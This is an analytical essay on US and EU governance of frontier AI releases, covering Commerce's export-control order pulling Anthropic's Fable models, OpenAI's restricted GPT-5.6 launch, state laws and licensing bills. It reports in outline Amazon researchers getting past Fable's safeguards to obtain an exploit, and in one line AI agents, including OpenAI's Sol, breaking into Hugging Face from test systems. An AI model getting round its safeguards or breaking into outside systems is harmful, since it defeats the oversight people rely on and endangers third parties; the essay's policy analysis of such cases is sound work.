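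The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's October 30 letter and list of documents, reports that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the framework between the remark and the letter, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

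Of the 30 records on the list, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from June 25 to September 17, so officials began clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received. It has a fair argument for withholding the names, since they would be useful to a hacker looking for a powerful model to steal, but it could still publish the criteria for choosing the partners.

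### If a developer disputes a designation

A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can ask officials to reconsider. The order lets officials share their assessments, so the developer might be able to point to a specific fault, such as a test question that was in the training data. But the order doesn't entitle the developer to see the assessment of its model, and it sets out no appeal process.

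The developer could also refuse to take part, or release the model before the review ends. The order penalises neither choice. But the company would have to consider how officials might use their other powers, as well as Anthropic's experience in June. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A company would have difficulty challenging the government in court. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. A designation that only invites a company to share its model may have no such consequences. The legal site Just Security argues that courts would quickly frustrate any attempt to impose a permit system without a basis in statute. But courts "cannot review action they cannot identify", as Protect Democracy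 says in its complaint, so this is less reassuring for a company that gets a phone call asking it to wait than for one that gets a written order.

Anthropic has won a court challenge to a different kind of designation. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal district judge found the government's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But the dispute began in February, and the judge ruled at the end of August. Unless a court stepped in urgently, a 30-day review would end long before a judge decided whether it should have started.

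A quick retest would be more useful to most developers than a lawsuit. The government could give the developer's cleared staff the score and the test conditions, and have a different team repeat the disputed part of the test within a week. CAISI already has the testers and the agreements to do this. A retest would cost the government little, and the test questions could stay secret.

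## Government orders to withdraw or limit a model

The June 2 executive order gave officials no power to block a release, but the Commerce Department already had a very similar power under export-control law. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, three days after their launch. The public regained access on July 1.

### From launch to shutdown

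On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to trusted partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

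On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, attributes the 90-minute deadline to Lutnick's letter, but the letter arrived more than four hours after the call.

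In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that evening, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models would have to go offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

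Two weeks of technical meetings followed. On June 26, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", he wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

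Much of this story depends on unnamed people with a stake in how it sounds.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Lutnick required licences for all foreign access | The letter, which Reuters and Bloomberg saw |
| President Trump directed Lutnick to call Amodei | A US official |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down | An Anthropic source |
| The government had approved Fable's launch | A person close to Anthropic |
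| Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone | A US official's account of a phone call |
| The administration wanted to punish Anthropic | Inference from their earlier disputes |

Unlike OpenAI's release of Astra, the order was signed. But if the official is right about Trump's role, the signature shows who took legal responsibility, not necessarily who made the decision.

### The reasons officials gave

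Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not mention Amazon's findings, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the suspected jailbreak.

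Officials gave reporters other explanations. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), others blamed Anthropic's attitude and claimed that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order. This complaint is strange because the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, and officials had until August to design it.

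The controls would end at different times depending on which explanation is right. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could not patch the government's computers. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, better engineering might not have helped.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence, usually through published rules. It can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public notice or comment. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented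 by comparison.

Export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a deemed export. This is how Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners inside the United States.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians. The second lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before.

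It is doubtful whether using a chatbot counts as an export. A user abroad receives answers but not the model's weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own models on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained, because the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority at least plausible, since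 the weights are clearly technology and some answers might be too, for example if they help somebody build a cyberweapon. But a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers and hardly any customers, and might exclude some of the people needed to fix the model.

Export law was also a poor fit for the stated danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied with the letter and kept selling Fable to Americans. That would have left the jailbreak available to American criminals and prevented a British hospital from using the model to look for flaws in its own network.

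### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing on July 14 that the order did not go through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off.

That fairly describes ordinary is-informed letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the law about emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties asked in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had followed that law's requirements for interagency review and public notice. If those requirements apply to interim controls, Kessler's answer was incomplete.

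Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House, but he denied that the order was based on a phone call. He attributed the order to the government's evaluation of the risks, and said this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Nobody has published that evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention. That statement does not make clear whether the tests came before or after the letter. Barely a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order, so any new testing before the order must have been quick.

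Lutnick does not appear to have acted alone, although there was no formal review. Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, describes an emergency meeting of senior officials that included Bessent, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff. Several agencies also took part in the decision to lift the controls, and CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes. The government therefore seems to have examined the model more thoroughly before restoring it than before withdrawing it. Withdrawing a model first and examining it thoroughly afterward makes sense in an emergency, provided the examination starts at once and someone is required to finish it.

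### Whether the order made anyone safer

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. A trusted company had reported a hole in the safeguards of a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. If the hole was serious, attackers could have used it while officials spent months writing a rule. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

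Anthropic's later tests showed that the demonstrated behaviour added almost no marginal risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position two days after the order.

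But these tests don't fully answer the government's worry, because someone who gets past a safeguard with an easy request might also get past it with a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, and that Amazon had got only requests of this kind through. Trying the same technique on requests for serious attacks would test this. CAISI could have done that within days, and perhaps it did, but there are no published results. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but the report comes from the company whose product was at stake.

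The order led to better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards. It is less clear that this justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Fable already passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so officials could have told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there while it worked on the filter. Fable could then have stayed available for other work, such as spreadsheets and essays.

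Security workers lost a useful tool too. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

### Suspicion of a political motive

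The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before the June order. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having kicked Anthropic out of his building "forever". In September, Lutnick explained why he now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). If he had applied a technical standard, he would more likely have talked about the safeguards.

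Other evidence suggests a genuine concern about security. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had earlier worked to restore contact between Anthropic and the White House. An official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and within two weeks the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. That request fits the official's description, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting browser flaws. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the OpenAI case as the answer to whether Anthropic was a special target.

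That answer is only partial, because the government made a request to OpenAI before launch but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties after launch. Officials could reply that Anthropic had first turned down a request. According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who has since joined OpenAI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness about security. The motives may well have been mixed, since officials who already distrusted a company would be quicker to believe the worst about its model. A published standard would have reduced the influence of that distrust on the decision.

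### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on June 26. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The list of companies was not public, and other companies had no way to apply.

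OpenAI's own rules allowed it to release the model. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Sol had found flaws in two browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the fastest route to a wider release. It said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

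CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

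Sol was among the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month. They did so from OpenAI's own test systems, so restricting access to approved partners would not have stopped them.

### The "de facto licensing" argument

The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic order, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret testing framework together amount to a licensing system, although none does alone. Congress never voted for such a system, and the White House official was right that OpenAI needed no permit under the executive order. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process, and a company that hears this will not treat the next request as optional.

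The threat can work even if a company doubts that officials would carry it out. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 13 days between its preview and its public launch. If OpenAI had known both figures in advance, and a day's withdrawal harmed it as much as a day's delay, waiting would have been the better choice only when the chance of an order was above 72 percent (13 ÷ 18). But withdrawing a product that customers already rely on is much more disruptive than launching it late. If each day of withdrawal did three times as much harm as a day's delay, waiting would have been better at any chance above 24 percent (13 ÷ 54).

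A normal licensing system also sets out what applicants have to do. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) summarises Kessler's more hopeful view that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Such standards would be good, but the framework officials finished in August is secret and reportedly leaves its main terms undefined.

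### What a fair emergency power would need

Some official should probably be able to stop a dangerous release quickly. If Amazon had found a method that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, even a few days' delay could have been disastrous. Anthropic itself wants the government to have this power, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order shows which protections the process lacked.

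An official should have to apply a stated test, such as whether the model, as released, gives attackers substantial help, not easily available elsewhere, in causing severe harm, and whether a narrower restriction would be enough. A test based on harm would also cover abilities that nobody had foreseen. For jailbreaks, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a more detailed scale with four criteria: how much capability the technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The scale doesn't yet include a score at which a government should act, and the companies that would be subject to it should not choose that score.

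The official should also give written reasons, because a company can't fix a problem that nobody has described. Anthropic spent the first hours of the dispute guessing what the problem was. Officials could put secret evidence in an annex for employees with security clearances and publish a short summary for everyone else. The official should also state what would end the order, which the House members asked about in one of their 12 questions to Lutnick.

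Every order should have an expiry date, because the case for acting on little evidence gets weaker once there has been time to collect more. A rule might let one official restrict a model for 72 hours, but require new evidence and a second agency's agreement to extend the restriction to 14 days. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on Monday evening, after Anthropic had met officials and the outside experts had sent their letter. The government might still have extended it, since its testers were not satisfied with the first fixes, but officials would have had to explain what Fable could do for an attacker that eight other models could not.

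People who did not issue the order should review it quickly. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before a court could do much. A small panel of technical experts from agencies outside the Commerce Department could repeat the reported jailbreak within two days, compare the results with those from other public models, and report to both the company and the official who signed the order. The panel's main job would be to determine, while the model was still offline, whether it needed to be offline. The courts could still decide later whether the order was lawful.

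## What laws and licensing bills fix and what they leave to officials

Howard Lutnick used export law against Fable because no American statute let an official block an AI model simply for being dangerous, and none did as of early December 2026. State laws in California, New York and Illinois make companies publish safety rules and follow them. The European Union (EU) also expects companies to decide how much risk they will accept, and its regulator can intervene if they get it wrong. Three proposals in Congress would let a federal official stop a release.

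### Exact duties around an open decision

The state laws are precise about who must comply. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and both reserve their heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that revenue matters only for that upper group. A start-up with no sales that trains a model above the threshold is therefore a frontier developer in California, where it must report serious incidents but need not publish a safety framework.

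Illinois's SB 315, like New York's law, takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the two older state laws as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. From 2028, SB 315 will also require large developers to have annual outside audits. The table compares the two older laws with the EU's rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules |
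|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger |
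| Who authorises release | The company | The company | The company |

A clerk could apply most of this table without knowing anything about AI, but not the last row. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A framework under which the chief executive reads a report and then decides would satisfy that requirement. The law sets no level of risk at which the chief executive must refuse to deploy.

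The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. SB 53 probably has more effect by making a company's promises enforceable, but this gives the company a reason to promise less. A violation would be hard to prove if the company promised "appropriate" filters, whereas a company that promised to block 99 percent of harmful requests would break the law by blocking 98 percent.

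### Europe's rule about acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above the computing threshold poses such a risk. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter, a signatory writes down how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. It normally uses measurable tiers of capability, and it must add a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate action, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards and assessing it again.

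This is a codified trigger for the release decision itself, which none of the state laws has. But the company chooses the tiers, the meaning of "acceptable" and the size of the margin. That margin could be much smaller than the sixfold one Anthropic dropped in 2024.

The Code is stricter about who is responsible for what. Under Measure 8.1, a supervisory body oversees the risks, executives take responsibility for managing them, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks the work. At least one executive who isn't in charge of research or product development must also support and monitor risk management. Meta's framework gives one officer authority over both testing and deployment, so Meta would probably need another executive to meet this rule.

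A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, usually before release. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what could invalidate that explanation, and how the company reached its decision. OpenAI's separate governance framework contains very similar language. Signatories don't need the AI Office's approval, so they can release a model while officials are still reading the report.

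The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since August 2, 2026. Officials can demand documents and test a model themselves. If their tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, they can tell the company to add safeguards, and they can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Officials may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding promises instead.

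European officials therefore have the power to stop a model, although the process suits a product already on the market better than one about to launch. If a developer has written that a certain risk is unacceptable, officials can't waive that criterion to let a release go ahead.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in whether a developer needs permission before every release or officials step in only when something looks wrong.

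| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the model or developer | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| What happens before release | The developer needs approval | The developer decides | The model must meet government standards |
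| Government's power to block | Refusing approval | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Blocking a release or issuing an emergency order, both by the Commerce Secretary |
| Status | Introduced December 3 | July version in committee, since revised | Discussion draft |

None of them is close to becoming law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release that Targeted News Service carried on December 3. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23. Trahan has since revised it without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the first version. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, but its backers were still asking experts for comments on the text. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

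The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is long and careful but still leaves much to judgment. It sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. The top tier covers those that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. These companies must hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Many violations cost up to $1 million a day, about a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that barely reaches the top tier.

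The verifier has to judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the July text, the level is acceptable if there is enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, since the expected harm is $5 billion, but fails if the chance is 5 percent, since the expected harm is then $25 billion. The break-even point is 4 percent, and nobody can currently estimate the chance well enough to tell whether a model is above or below it, so two honest verifiers could read the same test results and disagree.

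The definition also lets a company skip safeguards that are worth their cost. Say the company could halve the 1 percent risk with a $200 million filter, preventing $2.5 billion in expected harm. The model's benefits already outweigh its risks without the filter, so the company meets the standard and doesn't have to buy it. The definition would also allow a very useful model to be very dangerous. Congress could fix much of this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

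The July text lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it. In the example Anthropic uses to explain its own threshold, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the law, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to cover it.

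The government's strongest power under the FRONTIER Act is in section 8. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says this section lets the Commerce Secretary issue orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when catastrophic risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers any catastrophic risk that already exists, so every model with a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe would qualify. A court would probably read it more narrowly, since otherwise "imminent" would add nothing. Until then, the Secretary's lawyers would have considerable latitude in interpreting it.

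The SAFE AI Act would give officials much more to decide. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process for developers. Hashim and colleagues add that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI would also have trouble measuring the pace of AI progress, as Anthropic has.

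The new rules would also be slow to arrive. Officials could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the act's measures would wait 18 months. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. That could easily take 18 months too. If the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling at the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold over that period. In the meantime, officials could issue emergency orders but would have few of the standards meant to guide them.

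### Who has to prove what

Anthropic has proposed a different kind of blocking power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to issue the order, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

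The burden of proof could matter more than the number of deaths. In the earlier example of 100 models, just under half of the 17 flagged models were dangerous. If a judge required Commerce to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, all 17 would stay on the market unless officials found more evidence. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval first, so doubt would tend to count against release.

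Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That seems right if the new procedure replaced the government's existing powers, which have turned out to be very broad. Anthropic could reply that these powers are also badly suited to the job, as it learned in June. A judge would at least have asked Commerce what the danger was. But a court order takes time, and it would be strange to need one to stop a model that was already helping someone build a weapon.

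*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted another version of the idea, which would combine a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, and override state AI laws. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined more than a dozen other organisations in asking Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would still apply whichever of them passed.

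### A model nobody wrote a rule for

In September 2022, a fall in the price of British government bonds forced some pension funds to sell their bonds, which pushed the price down further and forced more sales. The Bank of England stepped in to stop the spiral. Suppose a company finishes a model that has modest skills in biology and hacking but is remarkably good at finding weaknesses like this. A tester asks it how a hedge fund could profit from a bond crash. It lays out a series of trades, each apparently legal, that would set off forced selling in three countries. People would place all the trades, and they would not need to hack or deceive anyone.

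In California, the company could release the model the same day. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm and partly by how it arises. A financial crisis would easily be large enough, but the model would also have to help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Helping a hedge fund place trades is none of these. The company would have to act only if its own framework covered financial crises.

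The EU's Code has a better chance of catching the problem. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security and to society as a whole. If the tester reports what she found, the company has to consider it, set its own criterion for acceptable risk and follow that criterion. If she doesn't report it, or her manager decides that financial advice is harmless, the AI Office may learn of the danger only after release.

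The July FRONTIER text has much the same list as SB 53. It also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a stock market crash would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. A verifier might mention the trades in a report, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would not cover them. Financial regulators could still pursue the hedge fund afterwards if it had broken their rules.

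Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would see the model before the company's own staff used it, so someone without a stake in the launch could notice the problem. The power to issue an emergency order would then depend on whether the final text covers any serious and immediate danger or only listed kinds. The MONITOR Act would make the company wait for approval, so an official could ask about the danger to the bond market, but she could refuse approval only if the statute allowed her to consider it.

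If Congress gives a licensing system a closed list of dangers, the system therefore handles unforeseen dangers no better than the other designs. An open-ended clause would let officials act on unlisted dangers, but they could misuse it by describing almost any unwelcome ability as a threat to society. One compromise would let officials act freely on listed dangers but delay a model's release only briefly over an unlisted one, while they explained publicly why it was comparable to those on the list.

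### An official without a sales target

A licensing official loses no revenue when she delays a product, so she can weigh harm to strangers more heavily than a chief executive can. Licensing also addresses the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. If every company needs approval, a careful one doesn't fall behind a careless one by waiting. That is probably the best argument for licensing, although a licensing requirement works only on companies the government can reach. An American licence would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

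Officials have incentives of their own. The public blames regulators when a model they approved causes a disaster but rarely notices the benefits lost to delay, so regulators may be too cautious. They may instead favor the companies if they hope to work for one later or have gotten used to seeing problems as the companies do.

This kind of capture can happen without corruption. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had far more engineers who understood the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Officials licensing AI models would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way, because the company that made a new model holds much of the knowledge about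 it.

Private verifiers are one answer to the shortage of experts. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote for an earlier draft, argues that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the division of labour, in which specialists assess companies while Commerce licenses the specialists and intervenes only in an emergency. But verifiers are also under pressure to make sales, and developers are their customers. The July bill tries to address this by requiring verifiers to show independence from the industry, and by revoking their licences if models they have passed turn out to be inadequately protected. Revoking licences is a good penalty because it gives verifiers a reason not to be lenient.

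How long a review can delay a model's release depends largely on what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release them if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

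Suppose companies submit three models a month and the agency can properly examine two. If models may be released when the deadline passes, one in three will eventually go out without a full examination. If they must wait, there will be 12 in the queue after a year, and a new arrival will wait six months. Under either rule, officials are tempted to rush. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a legal deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons, though the FDA disputed their data. The simplest remedy is to hire more testers and charge developers for them.

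Political misuse is harder to fix with money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post on the July bill, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new regulator without Senate confirmation. The post suggests that this may be a drafting accident, because the previous version gave the job to CAISI's director. Either way, a Secretary who disliked a company could choose the person who licensed its verifiers. Senate confirmation, a fixed term, and protection against being fired for an unwelcome decision would help, although the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such protection.

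Political misuse is a weaker objection to licensing than it sounds, because officials can already pull a model without a licensing law, as their letters and phone calls in June 2026 showed. A statute that required published standards and written reasons would give a vindictive official less room than she has now. But it would also make her power permanent and routine, and a company that needed her approval for every launch would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with her.

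### What a court can check

Courts treat a general rule differently from a refusal in a single case. Suppose an agency wants to hold back every model that scores above 70 on a certain test. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. The July FRONTIER text requires this procedure for all regulations issued under it. A company can then challenge the finished rule, and judges will ask whether the agency had the authority to make it and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence.

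Agencies do lose these cases. In 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The agency had argued that automatic seat belts would not work well but had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. A regulator who chose 70 would likewise need to explain why 60 or 80 would be worse. Since the *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

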